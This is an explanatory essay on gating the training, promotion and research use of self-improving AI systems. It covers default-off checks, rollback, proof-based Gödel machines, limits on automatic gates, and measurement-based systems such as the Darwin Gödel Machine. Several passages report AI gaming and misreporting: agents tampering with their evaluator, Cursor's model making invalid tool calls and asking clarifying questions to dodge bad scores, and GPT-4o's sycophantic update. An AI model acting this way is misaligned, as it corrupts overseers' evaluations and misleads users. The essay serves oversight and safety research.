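# Gating autonomous training and model promotion in self-improving AI systems

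## What is gated, and what it means for the default to be off

A self-improving AI system changes its own weights, code, prompts or tools in ways that carry into later work, or helps train its successor. Researchers wrote about such systems for decades before anyone could build one. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) sorted 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and found that parts of the idea are now engineering practice. Models revise their own answers, train on data they generated and rewrite the software around them. In nearly all of that work, an automatic signal scores each improvement, while people audit the results and control what is deployed.

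People exercise that control through gates. A gate is a check that a system must pass before a step in its improvement may happen, and it can consist of software tests, a person's signature or both. A gate is default-off when the step it controls cannot run unless the required evidence and an authorisation are both on record.

### The loop and its three gates

The model behind a chatbot is a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts those numbers so that the model's outputs score better on some measure, and fine-tuning is a short further round of training on a narrower set of examples. The model runs inside a harness, which consists of written instructions (the prompt), saved memory, tools, and the code that connects them.

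A hypothetical shop has a customer-service assistant that answers questions and issues small refunds, producing a few thousand transcripts a day. Each night, a program could select the conversations that ended well, fine-tune a copy of the model on them, test the copy, and swap it in before morning. The model serving customers is the incumbent, the copy is the candidate, and replacing the incumbent with the candidate is promotion. The next night's run would use the promoted model's transcripts, so whatever that model had learned, good or bad, would carry into the next round of training.

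*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a similar system that the company Cursor uses to update its coding model. Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' sessions with the current version, turns users' reactions into a reward signal, adjusts the weights, runs regression tests and deploys the result if the tests look good. The system runs more often than nightly, with each cycle taking about five hours.

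Such a loop can have gates at three points. The training gate comes before a training run, when the shop would need permission to fine-tune on a set of transcripts. The promotion gate comes before the new model replaces the current one. The research-use gate comes before the new model helps make another model, for example if the shop's assistant were to choose the good transcripts, write practice conversations or grade the next candidate.

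Passing one of these gates does not settle the others, because each concerns a different risk. The shop permits training before the candidate exists, so it can base that decision only on the data and the method. The promotion test measures how well the finished model answers customers. A model that answers customers well may still judge transcripts poorly, and poor judgments affect every later version, not just one customer. A promotion gate alone would also miss a model that a developer keeps away from customers but uses in research.

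An update can also be useful without being permitted. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng et al., 2026) splits the loop into running, feedback, proposal, selection and commitment. The selection step takes a score for how useful the update looks and, as a separate input, the safety and authorisation evidence it needs. Making no update is always an option. In this framework, a high score supports the claim that an update worked locally but does not authorise wider reuse.

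Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, set similar limits in November 2026. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* describes a rule against using any model that advances the frontier for research on upcoming models during the first 14 days after its training. Separately, Reuters reported that Anthropic delayed the pre-training (the long first stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks and pushed back the full internal deployment of a frontier model. Unlike a default-off gate, which stays closed until the required evidence is available, a waiting period on its own ends after a fixed time.

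### What happens when nobody acts

Suppose the shop adopted the opposite rule, and the nightly job trained and promoted models by itself unless an engineer stopped it. Someone could block training and promotion under either rule. But if the engineer went on holiday, the shop would get a new model every morning, whereas with the default off it would keep the one it had.

The argument for the second rule comes from computer security. A mistake in a list of what to allow usually blocks something useful, so somebody complains, while a mistake in a list of what to forbid lets something through and may never show up in normal use.

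When the default is off, a model is not promoted if the evidence for promoting it is missing. AWS's *Update the Approval Status of a Model* explains that a new model version in Amazon's machine-learning service can wait with the status "PendingManualApproval", and that deployment starts only when the status changes to "Approved". TFX, a toolkit for building machine-learning pipelines, works similarly. Its evaluator marks a satisfactory model as "blessed", and according to TensorFlow, the component that deploys models will not deploy one without that mark. Neither mechanism guarantees that a person reviewed the model. According to AWS's instructions, a script can set the approval based on a test score.

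Evidence can also exist but no longer apply. If the shop changed its returns policy on Monday, last week's tests checked answers against the old policy, so the test record needs an expiry date. The results may also belong to Tuesday's candidate when the file awaiting promotion is Wednesday's. The usual remedy is a fingerprint computed from the weights file, which changes whenever the file does. Before releasing a file, the gate compares its fingerprint with the one in the test record. The record needs the incumbent's fingerprint too. TensorFlow's *The Evaluator TFX Pipeline Component* lists a previously blessed model among the inputs for validation, and if the incumbent has changed since the test, the candidate was compared with a model that no customer is using.

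A gate fails closed if it blocks the step when its evaluator crashes, times out or returns no answer. Real software often lets the step proceed instead. KEDA, an add-on for the cluster-management system Kubernetes, includes small programs that vet changes before they take effect. KEDA's *admission webhooks* shows that in version 2.12 the failure setting defaults to "Ignore", so changes go through unchecked if the checker is unavailable. An administrator must select "Fail" to block them. An auditor therefore learns little from the existence of a gate without also knowing this setting.

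Failing closed can also be hazardous, because it can block repairs. In an exercise from iximiuz Labs' *Lesson in Kubelings*, a checker covers every kind of change to one section of a cluster but has no working program behind it, so the cluster rejects every write to that section. The lesson also describes a real outage in which a cluster blocked its own repair. Similarly, if the shop's gate covered every change of model, a crashed evaluator would leave the shop unable to replace a bad model. Restoring a version that the shop has already approved should therefore not depend on the evaluator.

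The easiest case to specify is an approval request that nobody answers. AWS's *Add a manual approval action to a stage* states that if a request in Amazon's release pipeline goes unanswered for seven days, the pipeline treats the step as failed and does not continue. The shop would want a much shorter limit, because a new candidate arrives each night and an approval meant for the previous one should not carry over to it.

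Massacci, a security researcher at the University of Trento, points out that denying by default is safe only if the denied state is itself safe. For the shop, that state means continuing to run yesterday's assistant, whose faults it already tolerates. This is usually fine, but not if yesterday's assistant is giving wrong advice about a product recall and tonight's candidate would fix it. Even then, the shop can switch the assistant off or correct one line of its prompt, and neither requires a gate that approves models by default.

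### The shop's three switches

Each switch needs its own record.

| Switch | Data source | Version identifier | Test results | Named approver | Rollback point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Tonight's batch of transcripts and the rule that selected them | The model that training starts from | Checks for private details and planted text | Owner of the customer data | Saved copy of the starting weights |
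| Promotion | The batch that trained the candidate | Candidate and incumbent | Unseen conversations, plus cases the incumbent handled well | Head of customer service | The incumbent, ready to restore |
| Research use | The material the model may select, write or grade | The model that will do this work | Its gradings compared with those of human staff | Someone outside the team that runs the loop | Last model and dataset made without its help |

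Who may write to these records matters as much as what they contain. The training program can log which batch it used, but test results should come from a separate service that neither the assistant nor the training program can alter, and only the named approver should be able to enter an approval. Kargwal's *Self-improving agents* recommends the same separation of proposal, validation and promotion, and cites an experiment with machine-learning engineering agents. When the agents could edit their environment, they tried to tamper with the evaluator in about half of the episodes. The attempts stopped when the experimenters locked the evaluator. Kargwal writes for a company that sells evaluation tools, but the design is not unique to vendors. Soni's *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) builds a similar system, with opt-in capabilities, acceptance tests written before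 the feature, and an improver that cannot edit the criteria used to judge its own changes.

The assistant can still influence its own training, because it writes half of every transcript and the transcripts are the training data. Cursor ran into a version of this problem. Its training pipeline originally discarded any example in which the model had made an invalid tool call, and Jackson and colleagues report that the model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid a bad score. Cursor then began counting invalid calls as failures. Similarly, a shop that dropped transferred calls from its nightly training batch could expect its assistant to start transferring difficult customers.

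### Two ways to be wrong

A gate can make two kinds of error: passing a candidate it should have blocked (a false acceptance) or blocking one it should have passed (a false rejection). *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a survey on robots, treats a gate as a trade-off between the two and gives a common rule, which admits a candidate only if a lower confidence bound on its improvement over the incumbent is above zero.

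Some made-up numbers show how the rule behaves. On 500 unseen conversations the incumbent resolves 400 and the candidate 410. The candidate has fixed 30 cases and lost 20 that the incumbent handled. The gain is 2 percentage points with a standard error of about 1.4, so the 95 per cent lower bound is roughly −0.3 and the gate says no. With the same proportions over 2,000 conversations the bound rises to about +0.8 and the candidate passes. If the gain was real all along, the first verdict was a false rejection, caused by nothing worse than a small test. (The 20 lost cases are a separate worry, because a net gain can hide them.)

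The choice of statistics matters just as much. With a more cautious bound, which assumes only that each conversation's score can move by at most one point in either direction, the gate would still reject the candidate at 2,000 conversations and would need about 15,000 to admit it. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* describes a simulated pushing task in which Ma and Wu tested different gates on the same stream of updates. A gate built on a similar conservative bound admitted none of them, while one using a paired test admitted 31.6 per cent at 2,000 episodes per stage. In separate runs, adopting every update produced better learning than either gate. This counts against strict gates, though a bad update in a simulation breaks nothing, and nobody has yet run the safety comparison on physical robots.

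OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, is a well-documented case of false acceptance. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how it passed review. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Offline tests and a trial with a small number of users generally looked good. Some expert testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI launched the update because of the favourable numbers. The evidence was present, current and about the right model, which is all a default-off rule can require by itself, but the tests did not cover the behaviour that went wrong. Better tests would narrow that gap but not close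 it. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) offers a proof that if candidates can depend on the gate's decision, any fully automatic gate must wrongly accept or wrongly reject something.

### What rollback leaves in place

Rollback restores the earlier version after a promotion goes wrong. OpenAI finished releasing the GPT-4o update on a Friday and saw by Sunday that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's prompt late that night to reduce the worst effects, then began a full rollback on Monday that took about 24 hours. The rollback could not undo the conversations people had already had with the updated model, including some in which they sought advice on personal matters.

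In the shop, a rollback would not recover refunds already paid or reach customers who had acted on wrong instructions. It would also leave the bad model's transcripts in the pool for the next night's training, unless somebody removed them. The rollback may also restore a version with the same fault. In Amazon's system, changing a model's status from "Approved" to "Rejected" deploys the latest version that is still approved. If a bad habit entered with Monday's model and the staff notice it on Thursday, that version is Wednesday's, which descends from Monday's. The shop has to know which versions inherited the fault, and it may have to go back to Sunday's. Chen and colleagues' survey of agent safety found plenty of work on admitting and containing changes, but little evidence on repairing the descendants of a bad change or testing the system after it resumes learning.

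Jackson and colleagues argue that real users expose cheating that a simulated test would reward, so each attempt to cheat becomes a bug report. Cursor's experience gives this some support, since production monitoring showed that its model had begun asking clarifying questions to avoid risky edits. The argument is strongest where users can inspect the work and discard it, as programmers often can. A customer who has already followed wrong advice about a medicine or a mortgage cannot do this, so in such cases a quick rollback is a poor substitute for a promotion gate.

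### Weights, prompts, memory and code

Besides fine-tuning, a system can change itself by editing its prompt, saving a memory, adding a tool or rewriting its code. Like new weights, these changes affect later conversations, whereas a retry within one conversation does not. The changes differ in how easily people can read and reverse them. Anyone can read a line in a prompt and delete it, which is partly why OpenAI could act on the prompt within hours. Fine-tuning spreads its effect across the weights, so people can't remove an unwanted behavior by finding and deleting a single weight.

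Kargwal matches the evidence required to the kind of change. A change to memory or a prompt needs a snapshot, repeated comparisons on unseen tasks, a regression check and a rollback path. A change to tool policy also needs checks on permissions, cost and failures, and approval by a person or a policy. For changes to code, weights or permissions, he asks for isolated testing by an independent evaluator, a broader safety suite, a staged release and a named owner who can reverse it.

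Where a change is stored is a sensible starting point, but an imperfect guide to how much harm it can do. A one-line memory telling the shop's assistant to skip identity checks on refunds could do more harm than a month of clumsy fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues similarly argue that the same content can be harmless as temporary context, unsafe as a lasting memory and critical once it becomes a rule in a workflow. If the shop's three switches covered only weights, an assistant that saved notes for itself could keep changing its behaviour with all three off, so the switches have to cover any change that carries over into later conversations.

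## Requiring proof: the Gödel machine and the limits of any automatic gate

The most demanding evidence a gate could require is a mathematical proof that a change is worth making. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a self-improving program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after finding a proof that the rewrite is useful. Schmidhuber named it after Kurt Gödel, the logician who showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system able to express arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable.

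### The Gödel machine's switch

The machine starts with two programs running side by side. One deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning program. The other searches for proofs, working from axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's initial code, the assumed behaviour of the environment, and a utility function, which is the quantity to maximise. In Schmidhuber's main example, utility is the total reward the machine can expect between now and the end of its life:

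u(s, Env) = E[ r(now) + r(now + 1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here, s is the machine's state, including all its software; Env is the state of the environment; r is the reward at each time step; and T is the last step.

The searcher writes a program that would carry out a rewrite, called switchprog, and tries to prove what Schmidhuber calls the target theorem:

u[ s(t₁) with switchbit = 1, Env(t₁) ] > u[ s(t₁) with switchbit = 0, Env(t₁) ]

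Switchbit is a single stored bit. If it is 1 at time t₁, switchprog takes over; otherwise the current software keeps running, which includes searching for other rewrites. The theorem is that switching at t₁ gives more expected utility than continuing to search.

The gate is off by default. The bit starts at 0, and the only instruction that can change it first checks that the latest proof ends in a target theorem. That instruction also stops if too little time remains before t₁, because a proof about one moment may not hold at a later one.

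Schmidhuber's earlier learners relied on measurement instead of proof. His success-story algorithm periodically undid any self-modification that had not been followed by faster reward, which amounts to automatic rollback. But fully testing a lifelong strategy takes a lifetime. A proof can establish the result in advance, and a finished proof is quick to check.

### What "globally optimal" is relative to

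A system that accepts every small improvement can get stuck, because an early gain may prevent a larger one. According to Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem, the Gödel machine avoids this: whenever it switches, switching is better than waiting for the searcher to find an alternative. The right-hand side of the inequality in the target theorem is the value of not switching, which already counts every rewrite the searcher might find later. If waiting were better, the inequality would be false, and the machine should not be able to prove it.

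This holds only relative to the utility function, the axioms, the initial searcher and the available time and memory. Schmidhuber assumes that the axioms are consistent, but they must also be true for the switch to actually be better. Consistent axioms that include a false claim about the environment can yield a valid proof that a bad rewrite is an improvement.

The utility function matters just as much. Schmidhuber notes that in some environments the machine maximises reward by becoming dumb. For instance, if the best plan is to repeat one pleasurable action forever, the machine may delete its proof searcher. A correct proof can also concern the wrong quantity. If OpenAI had proved that its April 2025 update to GPT-4o would raise users' ratings, the proof would not have shown whether the update made the model flatter users more.

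The Gödel machine can also rewrite the gate. It can replace its proof searcher, its target theorem or even its utility function, provided it can prove that the replacement is better by the old standard. Schmidhuber argues that this is safe because the first proof already accounts for the effects on all later modifications. The argument holds if the axioms are correct, but if they are wrong, one bad proof can remove the check that would have caught the next bad proof.

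### Why nobody has built a useful one

Schmidhuber wrote in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* that no practical implementation of the Gödel machine existed yet, and that one would probably need a thoughtful choice of axioms and searcher. Seven years later Bas Steunebrink, a researcher in his group, was still working on one. In *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*, an interview by Muehlhauser (2013), he described Sleight, a system in which a running program could stop to inspect itself at any of about 50 million points per second. He considered that part solved. He still had to describe the system's operation inside the system, and then find proofs about code that is running, has limited resources and contains the theorem prover, whereas automated reasoning usually assumes that the thing it reasons about does not change.

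The axioms are another obstacle. For the shop's assistant, they would have to describe what customers will ask next month and how they will react. Schmidhuber correctly replies that axioms of probability allow proofs about expected reward, but somebody still has to write down a realistic distribution of customers. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) say such proofs are hard to obtain for learning systems because evaluation is noisy.

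Perfect axioms would still leave a problem of self-reference. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent with a safe fallback action and a less trusted component that suggests alternatives. The agent takes the fallback unless a suggestion comes with a valid proof that it is at least as good.

Suppose the proposed change is to install a successor of the same design. To show that this is safe, the agent must show that whatever the successor proves is true. If both use the same axioms, T, then T must prove that everything provable in T is true. This would let T prove that it never proves the false statement "0 = 1", and therefore that it is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a system like T can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. So with standard axioms the agent cannot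 justify even an obviously harmless rewrite. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle, after a related theorem by Martin Löb.

Adding the missing trust as an assumption makes things worse. Fallenstein and Soares imagine an agent whose goal is for a button to be pressed at some point. It reasons that waiting is fine, because its future self will either press the button or find a proof that the button will be pressed later. Every future self reasons the same way, so the agent never presses the button.

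They argue that the Gödel machine runs into the same obstacle. Instead of switching, the machine can keep searching for proofs. If its axioms were inconsistent, that search could prove anything, and might by luck adopt the best possible program. The machine cannot prove that its axioms are consistent, so it cannot rule this out or prove that switching is strictly better. This seems slightly too strong. Schmidhuber gives the example of an environment where the best plan is to press a lever forever. Every step spent searching then loses reward, even if the search ends in the perfect program, so the proof that switching is better needs no assumption about consistency. But most of the rewrites that matter for recursive self-improvement are valuable because they lead to good rewrites later, and the obstacle does affect those.

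One partial remedy is to give each successor slightly weaker axioms than its parent, but an agent that starts at the seventh level gets only seven rewrites. Another is Fallenstein's endless sequence of theories, in which each can prove the next one sound, though only for claims of a restricted kind, such as the claim that the AI has not destroyed the world up to any given time. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests limiting which parts of its code a machine may rewrite, and *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) offers two logics that avoid the obstacle. None of these remedies supplies the axioms about customers.

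### A candidate that does the opposite

The Gödel machine ignores any improvement it cannot prove. *The Self-Improvement Problem*, by Moser and colleagues, shows that no automatic gate can work in general if it must also catch those improvements.

They treat every agent as a program. Let p be the incumbent and q the candidate. The true score, J, is deliberately simple: J(p) is 1 if program p, given the input 0, eventually stops and outputs 1. Otherwise J(p) is 0, including when p runs forever. The candidate is an improvement if J(q) > J(p). The gate, V, is a program that takes p and q and always stops with a verdict, 1 for accept or 0 for reject. Moser and colleagues ask for two properties:

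- Reliable: if V(p, q) = 1, then J(q) > J(p). The gate never accepts a non-improvement.
- Non-conservative: if J(q) > J(p), then V(p, q) = 1. The gate never rejects an improvement.

The proof starts by assuming that some gate V has both properties, and then builds a candidate on which it fails.

1. Take an incumbent p that stops and outputs 0, so that J(p) = 0.
2. Write a candidate q that contains a copy of V. Given the input 0, q runs V(p, q) and so computes the gate's verdict on q.
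3. If the verdict is accept, q outputs 0. If the verdict is reject, q outputs 1.
4. Suppose V accepts q. Then q outputs 0 and scores no better than the incumbent, so V has accepted a non-improvement.
5. Suppose V rejects q. Then q outputs 1 and beats the incumbent, so V has rejected an improvement.

Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can contain a complete description of itself, as step 2 requires of q. A program that prints its own source code is a simple example. The candidate always finishes because the gate inside it always finishes.

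Alan Turing's halting problem has the same structure. No program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, because one could write a program that runs the supposed decider on itself and then does the opposite of the decider's prediction. A perfect gate would also solve the halting problem. To find out whether a program stops, one could modify it to output 1 if it stops and have the gate compare it with an incumbent that scores 0. The modified program is an improvement exactly when the original stops.

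Rice's theorem generalises this. No program can decide any non-trivial property of what programs compute, as opposed to how their code looks. With the incumbent fixed, "better than the incumbent" is such a property. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) also derives the limit from Rice's theorem, and Moser and colleagues concede that their first result nearly restates the theorem. Their construction adds an explicit candidate that is good if the gate rejects it and bad if the gate accepts it.

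The limit also applies to an easier task. A gate must judge whichever candidate it receives, whereas a searcher only has to find one improvement among many proposals and may even read the code that generates them. Moser and colleagues defeat the searcher with a generator whose first proposal outputs 0 if the searcher picks it and 1 otherwise. All the other proposals are copies of the incumbent. Picking either the first proposal or a copy therefore yields no improvement. If the searcher reports that nothing is better, it is wrong, because the first proposal then outputs 1 and improves on the incumbent.

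Some repairs fail. A gate that flips coins and errs at most a third of the time does not help, because a slower program could simulate every sequence of coin flips and turn it into a perfect gate. Hiding the gate's code makes the bad candidate harder to build, but the candidate still exists, and a proposer can learn to predict the gate from its past verdicts. The theorem does not cover a gate that consults a person, since a person is not a program that the candidate can run, so human review might do better, though the theorem does not show that it does.

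None of the shop's nightly fine-tunes will contain a copy of the evaluator. The realistic risk is that the training process learns what the gate rewards, as happened with Cursor's invalid tool calls. Cursor corrected its scoring rule, but the theorem shows that no series of such fixes can produce an automatic gate that is right about every possible candidate. The theorem does not, however, give an estimate of how often a real gate would fail.

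### A score the gate can check

The impossibility depends on programs that may run for any length of time. Suppose instead that the gate uses a bounded score, which gives a program 1 only if it outputs 1 within T steps, and that it considers a fixed number of proposals, with a time limit for generating each. The gate can then run each candidate for up to T steps and return the first that beats the incumbent. Moser and colleagues prove that this procedure always finishes, returns only candidates that improve the bounded score, and finds one whenever the proposals include one.

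The self-defeating candidate no longer works here, because the gate has more computing time than any candidate it judges. The candidate has to run the gate, which itself runs candidates for up to T steps and so takes more than T steps in total. The candidate therefore cannot finish in time and scores 0.

Developers already do something similar with timeouts and fixed test suites. But the guarantee applies only to the bounded score, and Moser and colleagues show that a series of updates can raise that score at every step while the true score falls.

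Suppose the shop tests its assistant on ten kinds of question with a 30-second limit. The original version answers all ten correctly but takes 40 seconds on each, and customers would happily wait. Each update makes one kind of answer fast and breaks another.

| Version | Correct within 30 seconds (test score) | Correct but late | Wrong | Correct in total (true score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
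| Update 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Update 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Update 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Update 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Update 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The gate accepts all five updates, and each one does raise the test score, but by the end the assistant has lost half its correct answers. An incumbent that scores zero is unrealistic, but the same problem occurs at higher scores. Adding 90 kinds of question that every version answers quickly and correctly makes the test score rise steadily from 90 to 95, which an engineer looking at the test results would see as progress, while the true score falls from 100 to 95.

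Nothing in the chain involves an attempt to deceive the gate. Adding more questions of the same kinds, even ones the assistant had never seen, would not reveal the problem because they would have the same time limit. Comparing the latest version with the original would not reveal it either, because update 5 beats the original five to nil under the 30-second limit. With a 60-second limit, the gate would have stopped the first update, which gets nine questions right against the original's ten.

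Moser and colleagues therefore recommend a fast test each round and an occasional test with a longer time limit. If the shop ran the longer test only after update 5, it would have to return to the original version, since every update was worse than the version before it. They leave open how quickly the two scores can diverge when the proposer adapts to the schedule of longer tests. Limits other than time can also hide a decline. For example, a test restricted to single questions could miss a decline in long conversations, and a longer time limit would not help.

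### Safe because it rejects a lot

The theorem rules out a gate that is both reliable (never accepts a bad update) and non-conservative (never rejects a good one). Either property alone is easy to achieve, by rejecting every update or accepting every update, respectively.

Between these extremes is the gate that accepts an update only with a valid proof of improvement, as the Gödel machine does. If the proof system is sound, this gate is reliable, and the chain in the table could not pass it if the proofs had to be about the true score. However, the gate rejects infinitely many real improvements. A program can list every update that has a valid proof, but no program can list every real improvement, because some are improvements only because the incumbent never stops, and running the incumbent for longer can never confirm that. If the gate rejected only finitely many real improvements, adding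 them to the list of provable ones would produce the complete list, which is impossible.

Schmidhuber plays down this limitation, arguing that if no proof of a rewrite's value exists, "humans cannot do much either". But engineers routinely adopt useful changes on the basis of tests, without proof. His better reply is that results such as Rice's theorem concern infinitely many possible inputs, while a real machine encounters only a limited number of events in its life. We also cannot infer how many of the missed improvements anyone would want from the fact that there are infinitely many.

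In the single-author preprint *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (2026) tries to quantify the trade-off for safety. He compares a classifier, which labels updates safe or unsafe from their features, with a verifier, which accepts only updates it can prove safe. When safe and unsafe updates look partly alike, a classifier can reduce false acceptances only by also rejecting more safe updates. His example allows a total risk of 1.0 over a million updates, or a false-acceptance rate of one in a million per update. If typical safe and unsafe updates are one standard deviation apart, the best possible classifier accepts about 87 of a million safe updates, while his verifier accepts about 500,000.

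The verifier accepts only weight changes that stay close to a starting point known to be safe. If a change can alter behaviour by at most a known multiple of the change's size, then any sufficiently small change from that point is also safe. Scrivens tested this on GPT-2, a small language model by current standards, and the verifier accepted 35 per cent of safe updates and no unsafe ones. That result relied on an estimate of how sensitive the model's behaviour was to changes in its weights. With a proved bound, the method worked only for updates of up to 17,408 adjustable numbers, in a model with 124 million. The method also needs a precise definition of "safe", which exists for a robot avoiding an obstacle but hardly for an assistant giving advice.

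A gate that rejects most good updates would be very expensive for a company whose product depends on frequent updates, and developers have mostly settled for weaker evidence than a proof. Wu and colleagues replace the proof with a statistical certificate that caps the chance of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) notes that the Darwin Gödel Machine uses benchmark scores instead of a proof.

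## Keeping whatever scores higher: the Darwin Gödel Machine and SEAL

In 2025 two research groups built self-improving systems that try a change and measure the result instead of proving anything about it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, let a coding agent rewrite its own program, the harness around the model, without changing the model's weights. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, built SEAL, in which a language model changes its own weights by writing the material for its fine-tuning.

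### One round of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The starting agent was deliberately simple, consisting of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, and Python code that gave the model two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting whole files. Zhang and colleagues put this agent in an archive and ran 80 rounds, each producing one new agent.

A round begins with the choice of a parent. Every agent in the archive has a weight:

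w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

Here, a is the agent's benchmark score as a fraction, and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The first factor is larger for agents with high scores, and the second is larger for those with few children. For example, an agent that solves half its tasks and has no children has a weight of 0.5, about ten times the weight of a childless agent that solves a fifth of its tasks. Once the better agent has nine working children, their weights are about equal. Every agent can be selected except one with a perfect score.

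Next, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement, worded like a request to a software engineer. The parent makes the requested change in a copy of its own code, and that copy is the child.

The child is then tested on a benchmark. Zhang and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real problems to fix in open-source Python projects, and Polyglot, which consists of smaller exercises in several programming languages. On SWE-bench, the child first attempts 10 tasks, which test whether it can still edit code at all. If it can, it attempts 50 more. If it solves over 40 per cent of the 60 and ranks in the archive's top two, it attempts another 140.

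### What a child had to show

To enter the archive, a child had to compile and still be able to edit a codebase. On SWE-bench, about half of the children met these requirements. A child did not have to match its parent's score. Its own score affected how many tasks it was tested on and its odds of becoming a parent later.

The rule for keeping new versions was deliberately loose. Twice in the ancestry of the best SWE-bench agent, a child scored below its parent, and a rule that required improvement at every step would have discarded those versions. Unlike the Gödel machine, the Darwin Gödel Machine has no proof that switching to a new version is better than waiting, so it keeps lower-scoring versions that might lead to better ones.

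The archive rule therefore guided the search by keeping versions that might be worth building on. It did not test safety, so no child had to show that it respected its permissions, left other files alone or reported its work honestly. Any agent in the archive could write further versions, which is the step a research-use gate is supposed to control, but the only requirement for entry was working code.

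Zhang and colleagues did not deploy any of these agents in real development work, so they never needed a promotion gate. The shop would need one, because if it kept every assistant that could still answer a message and picked the next day's assistant from them at random, favoring higher scores, customers would sooner or later get a bad one.

### What the search found, and what it cost

Zhang and colleagues also ran the system with parts removed. These are the scores on the tasks used during the search:

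| Version of the system | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system, best agent | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always branch from the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent writes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |

On the full Polyglot benchmark, the gain was smaller, from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Some shrinkage is normal when a system picks the highest of many noisy scores on a small test.

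The gains came from ordinary engineering changes. The agent learned to view a range of lines and replace a piece of text instead of overwriting the whole file. It tried again if its first fix was empty or changed only test files. It also made several attempts at a task and used a model to choose among them. The best agent roughly matched the best open-source agent with independently reproduced SWE-bench results, which scored 51.0 per cent on the same 200 tasks.

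Self-improvement accounts for only part of the Darwin Gödel Machine's 30-point gain on SWE-bench. When the unimproved starting agent wrote every edit, the score still rose by 19 points. The remaining 11 points are the best estimate of how much the agents gained from getting better at editing themselves.

The version that always branched from the best agent is the closest to a strict promotion gate, since a child that failed to beat the leader could not become a parent. It scored about ten points below the full system on SWE-bench and eight below on Polyglot. This is decent evidence against putting a strict gate inside a search, although luck may explain part of the SWE-bench gap. Zhang and colleagues report repeated runs only for the full system on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.3. But a developer can search without a strict gate in a sandbox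 and still require strict evidence before anything leaves it.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the improvements held outside the setting that produced them. The best SWE-bench agent scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, a benchmark its search had never used, which was about double the starting agent's score. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the same agent solved 59.5 per cent of SWE-bench tasks, against 19.0 per cent for the starting agent. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the gains carry over between models, but the results of a separate search on Polyglot support this less well. Agents in that search were tested with OpenAI's o3-mini, and when Claude models replaced o3-mini, the best agent beat the starting agent by only about a point.

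A Darwin Gödel Machine run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost around $22,000. Testing one agent on 60 tasks cost about $350, so testing the 41 or so working child agents must have cost roughly $14,000 of that. Developers can test a change even when they can't prove it is an improvement, but each extra test costs money, which gives them a reason to test less.

### The sandbox and the people watching it

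Each agent ran in an isolated environment with strict time limits and restricted network access, and could modify only its own Python code. The researchers monitored scores and code changes, and the archive recorded every version's ancestry, so they could trace a fault or return to an earlier agent. They found no evidence of harmful behaviour.

They did not approve each child, however. The system tested its own modifications and continued without human intervention, which is the opposite of default-off. The limit on what any version could reach kept the experiment safe, and it applied equally to good and bad children. That seems a reasonable choice for a coding agent in a sandbox, but it would be a poor one for an agent with access to customers' accounts. Zhang and colleagues say that scaled-up versions could be unsafe, and they raise the idea of a component that the agent cannot modify and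 that can evaluate and halt the rest of the system.

### SEAL: when the change is to the weights

Zweiger and colleagues start from the observation that developers usually fine-tune a model on whatever text they have, even if the text is in a poor form for learning. A student would rewrite it as notes first. SEAL trains a model to do the same, and the notes it writes are called a self-edit. In the main experiment, one step works like this:

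1. The model reads a passage and writes a self-edit, which is a list of statements that follow from the passage.
2. A short fine-tuning run on those statements produces an updated copy of the model.
3. The updated copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The self-edit earns a reward according to how well the updated copy does.
5. The original model trains on the rewarded self-edits, so that it writes more like them in future.

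In its simplest form, the reward is 1 if the update improves the model's performance on the task and 0 if it does not. Zweiger and colleagues used a stricter rule for the passages. They sampled five self-edits per passage, tried each one three times and kept only the best.

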